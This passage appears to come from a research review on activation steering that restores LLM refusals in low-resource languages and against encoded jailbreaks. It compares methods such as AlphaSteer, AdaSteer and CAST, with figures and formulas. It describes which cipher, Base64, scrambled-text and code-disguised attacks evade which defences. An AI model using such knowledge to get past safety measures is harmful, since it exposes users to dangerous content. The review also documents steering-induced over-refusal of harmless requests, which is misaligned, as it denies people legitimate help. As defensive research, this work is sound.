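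For Llama-3-8B, Faruna also tried a narrower direction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many features. Clamping along one such feature raised refusals of harmful prompts by 70 points in Igbo, 62 in Igala, 53 in Hausa and 6 in Yoruba. Faruna concludes that this avoids over-refusal because steering changed the model's output probabilities only slightly, but did not count refusals of harmless prompts. In Igbo and Igala, the change in probabilities exceeded the limit Faruna treats as safe.

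#### Would the two thresholds hold for new languages?

Faruna proposes a rule for predicting where the method will work, based on how often the unsteered model refuses harmful prompts. Under this rule, steering will help little if the model refuses fewer than 15% of them and may reduce refusals if it refuses more than 60%. The rule would be useful because anyone could measure the refusal rate before trying to steer, but the evidence for it is weak.

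The lower threshold fits the autoencoder results on Llama-3-8B, where Yoruba started at a 14% refusal rate and gained 6 points, while Igala started at 16% and gained 62. With about 100 prompts per language, however, the two-point difference in starting rates is well within sampling error. But on Qwen, Igala and Hausa started at 2% and 4% and gained more than Igbo, which started at 22%. On the 70B model, Yoruba and Igala gained 100 points, so the model must have refused none of the prompts in those languages beforehand. Faruna calls the lower threshold a ceiling effect, but a low refusal rate leaves more room for improvement.

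The upper threshold depends on Arabic, which started at a 90% refusal rate on Llama-3-8B and lost 48 points with the autoencoder feature. Arabic also got worse on Qwen, where it started at 11%, so Faruna attributes the failure to the geometry of Arabic hidden states rather than the starting rate. Measurement error could also explain it, because Faruna's test may have missed refusals written in Arabic. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused about 84% of harmful Arabic prompts, far more than Faruna's 11%, though the prompts differed and perhaps the model version did too. In the earlier experiments, ablating the English direction raised compliance in Arabic as it did in other languages, which is hard to explain if the direction doesn't match Arabic hidden states at all.

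Ivanova's results contradict the rule at both low and high starting refusal rates, although they come from a different model and a fixed addition. Tajik and Bashkir started with refusal rates of 8% and 12%, and each gained more than 45 points. Belarusian rose from 75% to 99%.

Another of Faruna's measurements predicts the autoencoder gains better. It is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the average states of harmful prompts in English and in the target language. The three languages with the largest gains had the smallest distances (0.41 for Igbo, 0.55 for Igala and 0.60 for Hausa), while Swahili, Yoruba and Arabic were all at 0.90 or above. Six languages on one model are too few to set a new threshold, but the measure is worth testing on more languages and models. Faruna calls it "refusal centroid drift", but the earlier benchmark *LSR* (2026) uses that name for the share of English refusals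 lost in another language.

#### The MMLU results

Faruna also tested general ability on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and reports drops below 0.35 percentage points at every effective strength. But the individual drops are 0.28 points on Llama-3-8B, 0.35 on Qwen and 0.98 on Mistral. Even the largest is only about six questions out of 572. The bigger problem is that Faruna ran MMLU at lower strengths than those that produced the safety gains, using α = 2 instead of 25 on Mistral and 40 instead of 70 on Qwen. Faruna did not run MMLU on the 70B model with steering.

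Llama-3-8B's score on the English multiple-choice exam fell by only 0.28 points at the intervention strength that made it refuse every harmless prompt in Igala. So an English multiple-choice score can barely change even when the model becomes useless for ordinary requests in the language being repaired.

### What the source and target languages need

Transfer works much better from English to Bashkir than from Bashkir to English. A difference-in-means direction can only capture refusal if the model refuses some of the prompts used to compute it. In a language where the model answers nearly everything, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts may reflect their subject, or the harmfulness that Zhao and colleagues distinguish from refusal. The model therefore has to be well aligned in the source language, though not perfectly, since Belarusian worked as a source with a compliance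 rate of 25%.

The target language has to meet a different condition. A fixed addition can only be selective if harmful and harmless prompts already differ along the English direction. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured this difference as a share of the English one:

retained share = (r_en · r_target) / (r_en · r_en)

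Here r_en and r_target are the harmful-minus-harmless differences in the two languages. In the example above, with differences of (4, 0) and (1, 0), the share is 4/16, or 25%. Oppong and colleagues tested Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili with translations that native speakers had corrected. At layer 16 of Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the share was 27% for Swahili on Llama and below 10% in every other case, with several negative values.

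The share equals the cosine similarity multiplied by the ratio of the two lengths. The target differences were roughly 0.3 to 0.6 times as long as the English one, so most of the loss comes from the angle between them. This conflicts with Wang and colleagues, who found nearly parallel directions. The choice of languages probably explains part of the conflict. The method may also contribute, because Wang and colleagues kept only harmful prompts that the model leaned towards refusing and chose the layer where the direction worked best. Oppong and colleagues did not steer the models, so their results don't show what adding the English direction would do.

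The English direction can cause refusals even when the retained share is small, but those refusals will probably be indiscriminate. In Bashkir, adding the direction more than halved compliance with harmful prompts, even though the difference between harmful and harmless prompts was almost at a right angle to the English one at layer 30. Unless later layers separate the two kinds of prompt, compliance with harmless requests in Bashkir should have fallen about as much, but Ivanova reports no test of this.

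When the target language retains the signal, the direction may need less adjustment than the steering strength. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) studied a related direction in Qwen3-32B, which runs from states where the model plays a role to states where it acts as its usual assistant self. The cosine similarity between the English direction and those of other languages ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. Yet when they steered against a role-play jailbreak in nine languages, the English direction worked almost as well as each language's own. The largest significant difference in the rate of harmful answers was about 2 percentage points.

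English thresholds carried over much less well. Yoo and colleagues examined a method that, like Faruna's clamp, sets a minimum score along the direction. With the minimum set from English data, the model's average state in ordinary conversation fell below it in all 30 other languages, so the method would alter normal replies in all of them. The lowest-resource languages would need the largest push to reach the minimum. However, *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that vectors scaled for high-resource languages were too strong for low-resource ones and made their output collapse. Setting the strength separately for each language requires some prompts in that language, including harmless ones.

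## Low-resource languages: harm that is recognised but not refused

A gate's threshold and a steering vector's strength must suit the target language. Aziz and colleagues propose a method that takes the steering direction and strength from well-resourced languages and needs only a few dozen examples in the target language to adjust the gate. They tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

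They first extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and grouped these by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Ten high-resource languages have more than 1% each, seven medium-resource languages have between 0.1% and 1%, and six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) have less than 0.1%. The table gives refusal rates in per cent.

| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, medium-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
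|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 5.9 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 9.9 |

The averages combine very different refusal rates. Gemma refused 86% of harmful prompts in Swahili. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones.

### Harm stays decodable while its score falls

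Aziz and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction at the last token from harmful and harmless prompts in all ten high-resource languages. They chose the layer where ablating this direction reduced refusals most (layer 15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma and 10 in Llama). Ablation at these layers cut refusals of harmful high-resource prompts to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models, so refusal depends on this direction.

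They then scored prompts in the other languages along this direction. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above chance. Some languages had a high AUC but a very low refusal rate. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average than those in high-resource ones. When the researchers added the direction at increasing strengths, refusals recovered in many low-resource settings, but they peaked at a higher strength than in high-resource languages. This pattern matches the shifted target described in the background section.

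These results don't fully support the claim that the model "recognises" harm. The models refuse most harmful prompts in the ten source languages, so the direction probably mixes harmfulness with the coming refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated the two in English. The harmless prompts come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and don't match the harmful ones in subject, so a direction that tracked subjects such as weapons or fraud would also give a high AUC.

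### A gate fitted mostly to other languages

The threshold transferred less well than the direction from high-resource to low-resource languages. Classification with the transferred threshold was often poor, especially on Qwen and Llama, but adjusting the threshold with one or two labelled examples per class often improved it. Using the same examples to compute a new direction in the target language usually worked less well.

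The full method replaces the single score with a classifier that uses ten numbers:

1. For each high-resource language, compute the difference-in-means direction and scale it to length 1.
2. Stack the ten directions as the rows of a matrix and take its top ten right singular vectors, B. Since there are only ten directions, these vectors span all of them. The coordinates of a prompt's hidden state in this subspace are z = Bᵀh.
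3. Fit a logistic classifier, g(z) = w · z + c, to 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from each high-resource language, plus 32 of each from the target language.
4. Choose a threshold τ for g on the training examples.

Using ten dimensions instead of one modestly raised the classifier's average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.776 to 0.810. Using eight dimensions did almost as well as using ten.

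During generation, the classifier decides between adding and removing v̂, the harmfulness direction scaled to length 1:

h′ = h + λv̂ if g(z) > τ

h′ = h − (h · v̂)v̂ otherwise

The strength λ comes from the scores of high-resource prompts. It is the upper quartile of the harmful scores minus the lower quartile of the harmless ones:

λ = Q₀.₇₅(harmful) − Q₀.₂₅(harmless)

Suppose the upper quartile for harmful prompts is 8 and the lower quartile for harmless ones is −2, so λ = 8 − (−2) = 10. Suppose also that the model refuses when the score exceeds 5. A user asks in Amharic how to forge a prescription, and the hidden state scores 1, too low for a refusal. If the classifier labels the prompt harmful, steering by λ raises the score to 11 and the model refuses.

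The result even exceeds the upper quartile of 8. Under this rule, any prompt that starts above −2 ends up above 8, so the push is large enough for most shifted prompts, even though λ is the same for every language. It also makes the classifier's mistakes more serious. A harmless question about renewing a prescription, with a score of −1, would move to 9 if the classifier labelled it harmful. If the classifier missed the forgery request, ablation would lower its score from 1 to 0 and remove the little signal it had.

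### Gains over an unsteered model

Aziz and colleagues compared their method with CAST, the conditional method from *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, and with AdaSteer. The next table shows selectivity in percentage points, averaged over the six low-resource languages. "Matched data" means a method received the same high-resource prompts and 32 target-language examples per class.

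| Method | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 15.3 | 60.1 | 26.6 | 34.0 |
| New gate, high-resource data only | 38.6 | 75.6 | 19.0 | 44.4 |
| New gate, with 32 target examples per class | 42.4 | 79.6 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| CAST, matched data | 15.4 | 63.0 | 22.5 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer, matched data | 11.3 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 6.8 |
| CAST, its own released data | 19.2 | 62.9 | 10.5 | 30.9 |
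| AdaSteer, its own released data | 12.0 | 48.0 | 28.1 | 29.4 |

In the first table, the unsteered models refuse on average 43.9% of harmful prompts and 9.9% of harmless ones, a difference of 34.0 points. The new method raises these rates to 67.2% and 12.7%, which widens the difference by 20.5 points. The unsteered models are a more useful baseline than either rival method, because CAST with matched data does no better than they do and AdaSteer does much worse.

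CAST failed in different ways on different models. On Qwen with matched data, it left the average refusal rate for harmful prompts almost unchanged at 28.9%, so its gate may rarely have opened for them. On Llama with its own data, it made the model refuse 89% of harmful prompts in Sinhala but also 81% of harmless ones.

AdaSteer did poorly, although Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) reported in *AdaSteer* that it stopped 86% to 100% of attacks in a multilingual set, compared with 4% to 46% for CAST. They measured over-refusal on XSTest and OKTest, which are in English, so they could not see whether the method refused harmless requests in other languages. With its original data, AdaSteer made Qwen refuse 72% of harmful prompts in Amharic and 82% of harmless ones.

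The way AdaSteer sets its steering strength may explain this. It adds one vector towards refusal and another towards compliance, and calculates a separate strength for each from the prompt's hidden state. The push towards refusal grows as the state lies further on the answering side. If a low-resource language shifts all prompts to that side, harmless ones will also be pushed strongly towards refusal. The compliance vector is meant to offset this push, but its strength depends on a score that may have shifted too.

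#### Llama needs examples in the target language

With no target-language examples, the new gate made Llama less selective than it was without steering. Refusals of harmful prompts fell in all six languages, for example from 45% to 25% in Khmer. Ablation is the likely cause, because the method removes the direction from every harmful prompt the classifier misses. Leaving those prompts unchanged would probably have avoided most of the loss but caused some extra refusals of harmless prompts.

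Adding 32 examples per class made Llama more selective than it was without steering in every language. The examples don't always have to be in the language being repaired. On Gemma, classifiers fitted with examples from one low-resource language did about as well on the other five as on that language (F1 of 0.91 in both cases). On Llama, the score dropped from 0.80 to 0.63, with no clear pattern by script or language family. A developer would therefore have to test each new language before using the method.

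### What steering leaves unrepaired

Each model received 3,432 harmful test prompts across the six languages. After steering with target-language examples, Gemma still failed to refuse 315, Qwen 1,281 and Llama 1,786. Aziz and colleagues split these failures by whether the gate had labelled the prompt harmful.

| Model | Gate missed the prompt (%) | Gate caught it, but no refusal followed (%) |
|---|---|---|
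| Gemma | 93.7 | 6.3 |
| Qwen | 32.2 | 67.8 |
| Llama | 49.7 | 50.3 |

A better gate could fix most of Gemma's failures but only a third of Qwen's. Qwen's results in Amharic show this most clearly. The gate caught 84% of the harmful Amharic prompts, but 52% of all harmful Amharic prompts were caught, steered and still not refused. Those failures occur between the edited hidden state and the response.

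Some of these responses may not have been answers, because the judge was instructed to count garbled, irrelevant or wrong-language text as a non-refusal. Steering could have caused some of this text, since *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* reports that vectors scaled for high-resource languages can make output in low-resource ones collapse. We can't tell from the refusal rates alone how many of Qwen's remaining failures were usable harmful answers.

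A second test used IndoSafety, a set of human-checked prompts in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau, some about risks specific to Indonesia, such as regional separatism. Steering raised refusals of harmful prompts from 6% to 68% on Qwen, from 15% to 89% on Gemma and from 16% to 60% on Llama. The effect is therefore not limited to machine-translated prompts. However, this test included only harmful prompts, and steering all of them without a gate worked slightly better. Llama failed to refuse half of the prompts about regional sensitivities, even though the gate had caught them.

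To check whether steering reduced the models' ability, Aziz and colleagues tested them on Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of the MMLU exam, in the four low-resource languages it covers. Average accuracy rose by 0.4 points on Qwen and 0.6 on Gemma and did not change on Llama. But the unsteered scores ranged from 23.0% to 34.5%, and guessing among four options gives 25%, so most of the models had almost no measurable ability to lose on this test. The small rise in refusals of harmless prompts is better evidence that the models remain usable, though it doesn't show whether their answers got worse. The method added only about 1% to 2% to response time.

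### Evidence of a weaker signal

Ifebi and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but made the comparison harder by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar length and structure. For example, they paired a request for a letter inciting violence with a request for a letter encouraging peace. They then trained a separate classifier on the hidden states in each language. In Swahili, the classifiers separated harmful from harmless prompts well, with an AUC of at least 0.85, even though the models answered many of the harmful prompts. This agrees with Aziz and colleagues' results. In Yoruba, the AUC fell close to chance in the late layers.

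The Yoruba results at least partly conflict. A classifier trained on Yoruba should detect any linear signal that a direction from other languages can detect, so its near-chance performance is stronger evidence that the signal is absent than a failed transfer would be. The choice of layers may explain some of the difference, because Aziz and colleagues took their scores from the middle of the network. The choice of harmless prompts probably matters more. If everyday Alpaca instructions are easier to distinguish from harmful requests than closely matched harmless prompts are, the gate will raise more false alarms on real questions about sensitive subjects than its 12.7% average suggests.

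The retained shares below 10% that Oppong and colleagues found in most cases sound incompatible with an AUC of 0.85, but the two figures measure different things. Let G be the distance between the harmful and harmless averages along the English direction in English, and p the share that the other language retains. If the scores in that language are normally distributed, with the same spread σ in both groups, then

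AUC = Φ(pG / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With G = 10 and p = 0.1, the averages are only 1 apart. If σ is 0.5, the AUC is still 0.92, but if σ is 2, it is 0.64. A small retained share can therefore go with good separation as long as each group is compact.

A negative share, however, means that the harmful average is below the harmless one, so under these assumptions the AUC is below 0.5. Oppong and colleagues found a share of −7.4% for Amharic on Llama and −1.1% for Swahili on Qwen. Aziz and colleagues found AUCs far above chance for the same languages on models from the same families, so here the findings conflict.

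Several differences in method could explain the disagreement. Oppong and colleagues computed their direction from English alone and report their main results at layer 16 of every model, while Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages and used layer 10 for Llama. The prompts also differed, with Oppong and colleagues using Do-Not-Answer, a set of questions that a responsible model should decline, in translations corrected by native speakers. They also point out that the models split Amharic words into many small fragments, which could distort the hidden states before any safety processing. Running both analyses on the same prompts, at several layers, would settle much of the disagreement.

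The two groups largely agree on the behaviour itself. Native speakers who read the responses for Oppong and colleagues describe Mistral answering a harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so the model evidently understood the request well enough to comply. The study's prompts adapted to local culture produced nearly the same hidden states as literal translations (the harmful-minus-harmless differences had a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more), so unfamiliar cultural references don't seem to be the main cause of failure.

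### Refusal that forms while the model writes

A model can recognise harm in several languages without refusing in all of them. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, an open model built for English and the major Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many specialised subnetworks, and it writes out its reasoning before answering.

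They compared English with Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In the middle of the network, the English harmfulness direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with those of the Indian languages. The English difference was longer, at 37.4 against 22 to 25, so the Indian languages retain roughly 53% to 60% of it by Oppong and colleagues' measure. The African languages retained far less, but Sarvam-30B was built for these Indian languages, so the contrast is weak evidence about languages that a model has barely been trained on.

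Kompella and Mahajan then computed a refusal direction from the responses by taking the difference between cases where the model refused and cases where it complied. This direction was nearly at a right angle to the harmfulness direction at every layer, and most of the difference appeared in the last layers. This doesn't contradict Aziz and colleagues, whose direction comes from the prompt and works in the middle layers.

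In the steering tests, adding the harmfulness direction at layer 10 in a single pass made refusal words more likely at that layer, but the effect had vanished by the final layer. Adding it at every step of generation made the model refuse 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered and only 4% of harmless ones. A random vector of the same length changed about 13% of responses, and steering along the refusal direction changed at most one in five. The harm signal therefore appears to affect the response gradually, and a direction that describes refusal accurately may still be ineffective for steering.

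The late stage also differs by language. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten subnetworks in each layer whose use was most closely related to harm. The English list shared five to seven entries with each Indian language's list in the middle layers, but at most two in the last layer. If refusal depends on language-specific processing near the output, repairing the signal in the middle layers could fail to produce a refusal. That would fit Qwen's failures in Amharic, though Qwen2.5-7B has no such subnetworks, so some other mechanism would have to be responsible. The 65% figure for Sarvam-30B also comes from fairly few prompts, with a confidence interval of 50% to 78%.

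### Refusing, complying and failing to understand

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, tested how well models understand harmful requests by asking them to summarise each request's goal in English. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B, identified 99.2% of the goals when the requests were in English. In Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, they identified between 10.0% and 48.4%. Larger open models and commercial ones identified between 60.1% and 94.7%.

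In another test, the models first retrieved a web page with harmful content and then had to answer in the language of the page. Nawal and colleagues used a language model to sort the answers that their judge had rated as not harmful. When the small models answered in Igbo or Swahili, 17.9% of these answers were genuine refusals. Another 79.2% cited the language as a problem or weren't usable. This share falls to 62.5% if generic answers, which might be deliberate evasions, don't count as failures. In the larger and commercial models, 70% to 91% of such answers were refusals. No human checked the sorting, but the difference between small and large models is too big for a few wrong labels to explain.

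These results change what the refusal rates in Aziz and colleagues' study mean, but don't contradict them, because the study counted refusals rather than harmful answers. An average refusal rate of 43.9% doesn't imply that the other 56.1% of responses were harmful, because some were probably useless. The rate could also overstate how often the models refused for safety reasons, since a reply that the model can't help because it doesn't know the language may count as a refusal. Faruna found that most flagged refusals from smaller models were of this kind, which could be why Qwen refused 40% of harmless prompts in Yoruba even without steering.

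Leaving out Yoruba raises the new method's average selectivity from 54.5 to 56.9 points, so the main result doesn't depend on that language. The choice of judge matters more. When Aziz and colleagues rescored responses with Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, Qwen's measured refusal rate on harmless prompts rose by an average of 12 points in four low-resource languages, while the rate on harmful prompts hardly changed.

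Poor comprehension also makes it harder to tell whether a model has recognised harm. A small model could pick out one alarming word in a Khmer sentence without understanding the request, and that might be enough for a high AUC. Steering such a model towards refusal would turn some confused replies into refusals without preventing much harm. The benefit should be larger in models that understand the language well but refuse too rarely.

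Commercial models usually understand low-resource languages better, but not all of them are less safe in those languages than in English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of models from five families in ten languages, varying settings such as the randomness of the output. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, but 22 of the configurations, including all 16 from the Grok family, gave unsafe responses most often in English. Misunderstanding doesn't explain Grok's pattern, because it showed up in only 2.2% of Grok's responses. For models that are least safe in English, English inputs would be the wrong source of internal states for the repair.

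## Ciphers, encodings and code

To refuse a harmful request in Base64 or a cipher, the model must first decode it. Most of the methods above measure harm in the hidden state at the end of the prompt. If the model works out the meaning only while writing its response, that state may look the same for harmful and harmless requests. This is the merged case from the background section, in which no added vector can separate the two groups. The states might separate later, once the model has written out part of the decoded text. This is a hypothesis. Most of the available evidence concerns whether a model can read an encoding at all, and little of it shows when the model works out the meaning.

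### Can the model read the request?

Small models often can't read standard encodings. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct out of its Base64 test for this reason, and none of its models could decode ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher. In the Base64 test, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gave clearly harmful answers to 21% of requests, and the 32-billion-parameter version did so for 18%.

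Probes can detect harmful intent in enciphered text once the model can read the cipher. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied probes for harmful intent to five ciphers that the model couldn't read, and the AUC was only 0.57 to 0.67. After the model was fine-tuned to read the ciphers, the same probes reached 0.96 to 0.99 without retraining. This suggests that the model represents decoded harm much like ordinary harm, which is encouraging for borrowing internal states from ordinary inputs. But it doesn't show whether the signal appears while the model reads the input or while it writes the response.

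Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, fitted a harmfulness direction to plain requests and used it to score encoded versions of the same requests. It seemed to separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but because the requests were the same, it could have been matching individual requests. When they tested it on requests not used for fitting, the AUC fell to between 0.62 and 0.81, and they withdrew the result. Request length alone gave an AUC of 0.65, so the lowest AUCs may not reflect harmfulness.

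Safety training can fail in a similar way on requests disguised as code, even though the model can read them from the start. *CodeMimicry* (2026) found that successful attacks written as code-completion tasks scored much like harmless code along a refusal direction at every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

### AlphaSteer's null-space constraint

AlphaSteer, the learned linear map introduced in the background section, changes a hidden state h to h′ = h + λΔh. Sheng and colleagues collect the states of about 14,000 harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix H_b and require ΔH_b = 0, so that the edit leaves these states unchanged. To achieve this, they write Δ = Δ̃P, with P = UUᵀ. The columns of U are the eigenvectors of H_bH_bᵀ with eigenvalue zero. For any such eigenvector u,

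0 = uᵀH_bH_bᵀu = ‖H_bᵀu‖²

so u is at a right angle to every harmless state in the sample. It follows that PH_b = 0, and therefore ΔH_b = Δ̃PH_b = 0 for any choice of Δ̃.

This leaves Δ̃ free to fit the harmful prompts. With their states as the columns of H_m, and copies of the refusal direction as the columns of R, the regularised least-squares solution is

Δ̃ = RH_mᵀPᵀ(PH_mH_mᵀPᵀ + αPPᵀ)⁺

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse and α penalises large maps. In practice, Sheng and colleagues treat the smallest 60% of the eigenvalues as zero, so the protection is only approximate. On Llama, the other 40% of directions contained 96% to 99% of the squared length of harmless test states, which leaves little for the map to act on.

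The protection covers only inputs that resemble the harmless sample. Suppose harmless states lie along the first coordinate, such as (1, 0) and (3, 0), and a harmful text request has the state (1, 2). P then keeps only the second coordinate. With λ = 1, a map that turns a second coordinate of 2 into the refusal vector (4, 0) leaves the harmless states unchanged and moves the harmful one to (5, 2). Now suppose a harmless message in Base64 has the state (1, 3) because it looks unlike anything in the sample. The map adds (6, 0), a stronger push than the harmful request received. In a real model, the push depends on how closely the unfamiliar part of a state resembles that of the harmful training prompts.

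### Results on encoded attacks

Sheng and colleagues state that the harmful training data contained none of the attack types in their test, so the map had to transfer from other harmful text, including other jailbreaks, to encoded requests. They also report very little word overlap between the training and test prompts, but this means little for encoded text, since two different requests in Base64 would share almost no words. The harmless sample consisted of everyday instructions, maths problems and prompts from Coconot, a dataset about when models should decline. It apparently contained no encoded text either.

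The table shows the percentage of attacks stopped before and after adding AlphaSteer. "Cipher" attacks hide the request in a code. The "Jailbroken" set is named after the 2023 paper and, according to Sheng and colleagues, uses encodings such as Base64. Utility is the average of four scores: the share of harmless XSTest prompts answered, AlpacaEval (a test of general instruction following) and two maths tests.

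| Model | Cipher | Jailbroken | Average of five other attacks | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 → 63 | 75 → 92 | 54 → 99 | 67.1 → 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 100 | 71 → 95 | 14 → 97 | 77.6 → 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 → 100 | 68 → 99 | 21 → 98 | 63.8 → 62.4 |

AlphaSteer worked as well against Cipher as against the other attacks on Qwen and Gemma, but much less well on Llama. The protected region may be part of the reason. When Sheng and colleagues treated 90% of the eigenvalues as zero instead of 60%, AlphaSteer stopped 98% of Cipher attacks on Llama, but the model's utility score fell to 63.4. Llama's cipher states may therefore lie partly among the harmless ones.

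One of the other five attacks, ReNeLLM, hides requests in tasks such as improving code or editing a table. AlphaSteer stopped at least 98% of these attacks on all three models. The harmful words in these requests can remain readable, as in a published example that asks the model to improve code for a fraudulent online shop. Responses to requests disguised as code may therefore be easier to repair than responses to requests whose words are encoded.

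Scrambled text needed much stronger steering than readable attacks. On Llama, a strength of λ = 0.1 was enough to stop 99% of attacks from AdvPrompter, which adds fluent text to a harmful request. In one variant of FlipAttack, which scrambles the order of characters or words, AlphaSteer stopped 2% of attacks at λ = 0.4, 49% at 0.45 and 99% at 0.5, the default. The default is therefore barely above the point where the defence stops working. Such text may give the map only a weak signal, or the model's states may start further from refusal.

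A published Base64 example also raises doubts about the scoring. Without a defence, Llama replied in Base64 that decodes to nonsense, and with AlphaSteer it refused in plain English. Sheng and colleagues' judge could only label each response "reject" or "jailbreak", so turning nonsense into refusals could count as a safety improvement. This matters most for Llama, which probably couldn't read the Base64 requests.

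The harmless test prompts were all in ordinary language, so the utility scores don't show whether AlphaSteer would refuse a harmless encoded request. Such scores can also miss over-refusal of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested four steering methods, including AlphaSteer, and found that this over-refusal could be severe while MMLU scores barely changed.

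### Harmless encoded requests

Zhang and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets. All four models could usually read the encoded text. The encoded prompts also included a sentence announcing the encoding, so the researchers tested that sentence with ordinary text after it. The table gives the percentage of requests refused, harmful first and harmless second.

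| Model | Plain | Announcement, plain text | Announcement, encoded text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93 / 10 | 99 / 83 | 98 / 99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93 / 11 | 92 / 12 | 88 / 33 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 96 / 16 | 98 / 46 | 93 / 50 |
| Mistral-7B | 37 / 1 | 60 / 12 | 91 / 64 |

Llama's selectivity fell from 83 points to −1, and the announcement alone caused most of the loss. On Qwen, the changed letters caused nearly all of it. The models already refuse most harmful requests in this encoding, so a repair needs to make them answer more of the harmless ones. Adding a refusal direction could only make them answer fewer of those.

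The effect depends on the encoding. When requests were written in Unicode mathematical bold letters, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, while Qwen refused 86% of harmful requests and 9% of harmless ones. None of the four models could read Base64.

These high refusal rates seem to contradict the finding that undefended Llama stopped none of the Cipher attacks, but the attacks and the scoring both differ. Zhang and colleagues told their judge to count a response as a refusal if it only repeated the request or was irrelevant to it. When two other language models relabelled a sample, they classed 63% and 49% of the supposed refusals as repetition or irrelevance. A confused answer can therefore count as a refusal in one study and as a successful attack in another.

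### Transfer from one jailbreak to another

An early study gave reason to hope that a single correction might work for many kinds of attack. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, paired 352 harmful requests with jailbreak versions of the same requests. For each type of jailbreak, they computed the average shift in the hidden state at the last token of the instruction:

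v = mean (h_jailbreak − h_plain)

They then subtracted this vector while the model processed other attacks. The method resembles CMRM, with a jailbreak in place of a picture.

The vectors for most jailbreak types had cosine similarities of about 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and a vector from one type also worked well against others. Ball and colleagues tested this on attacks that had succeeded on four older models. Subtracting any one type's vector lowered the average success rate across types from 100% to below 14%, and often to zero. Subtracting a random vector of the same length lowered it to between 57% and 71%, partly because it made some answers incoherent. The test included no harmless requests.

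Ball and colleagues left out Base64 and ROT13, so the result doesn't extend to them. In the jailbreaks they studied, successful attacks usually lowered the harmfulness score at the end of the instruction, but a larger drop didn't reliably come with a higher success rate. They also tracked this score token by token through the prompt and the response. Tracking it the same way for encoded requests, both harmful and harmless, would directly test the timing hypothesis.

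Later results are less uniform. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) computed an average direction from one set of jailbreaks and added it to a Gemma model's hidden states as it processed other jailbreaks. The model refused only about 34% of those.

*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences on seven kinds of attack. The table shows the percentage of attacks each defence stopped on Llama-3.1-8B, with Sheng and colleagues' Cipher results for the same methods where they exist. InferAligner, Surgical and Jailbreak Antidote are other steering methods that use directions computed in advance.

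| Defence | Average of six other attacks | Cipher | Cipher, Sheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| InferAligner | 84 | 0 | – |
| Surgical | 87 | 10 | 61 |
| CAST | 74 | 0 | 67 |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 79 | 61 | 0 |
| AdaSteer | 94 | 82 | – |
| TERM | 97 | 99 | – |

InferAligner, Surgical and CAST stopped most of the other attacks but hardly any Cipher attacks, so success on readable jailbreaks doesn't guarantee success on encoded ones. The two sets of Cipher results also differ by more than 50 points for every method they share, which makes any ranking of defences on this attack unreliable. Even undefended models score very differently in the two tests. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, stopped 47% of Cipher attacks in Sheng and colleagues' test and 99% in Dang and colleagues'.

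In the test by Dang and colleagues, newer models do well on Cipher without a defence. Qwen3.5-9B stopped 96% of the attacks. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, stopped 95%, but it stopped only 13% of the attacks in AutoDAN, a set of automatically written jailbreaks, so it probably failed to decode many of the ciphers.

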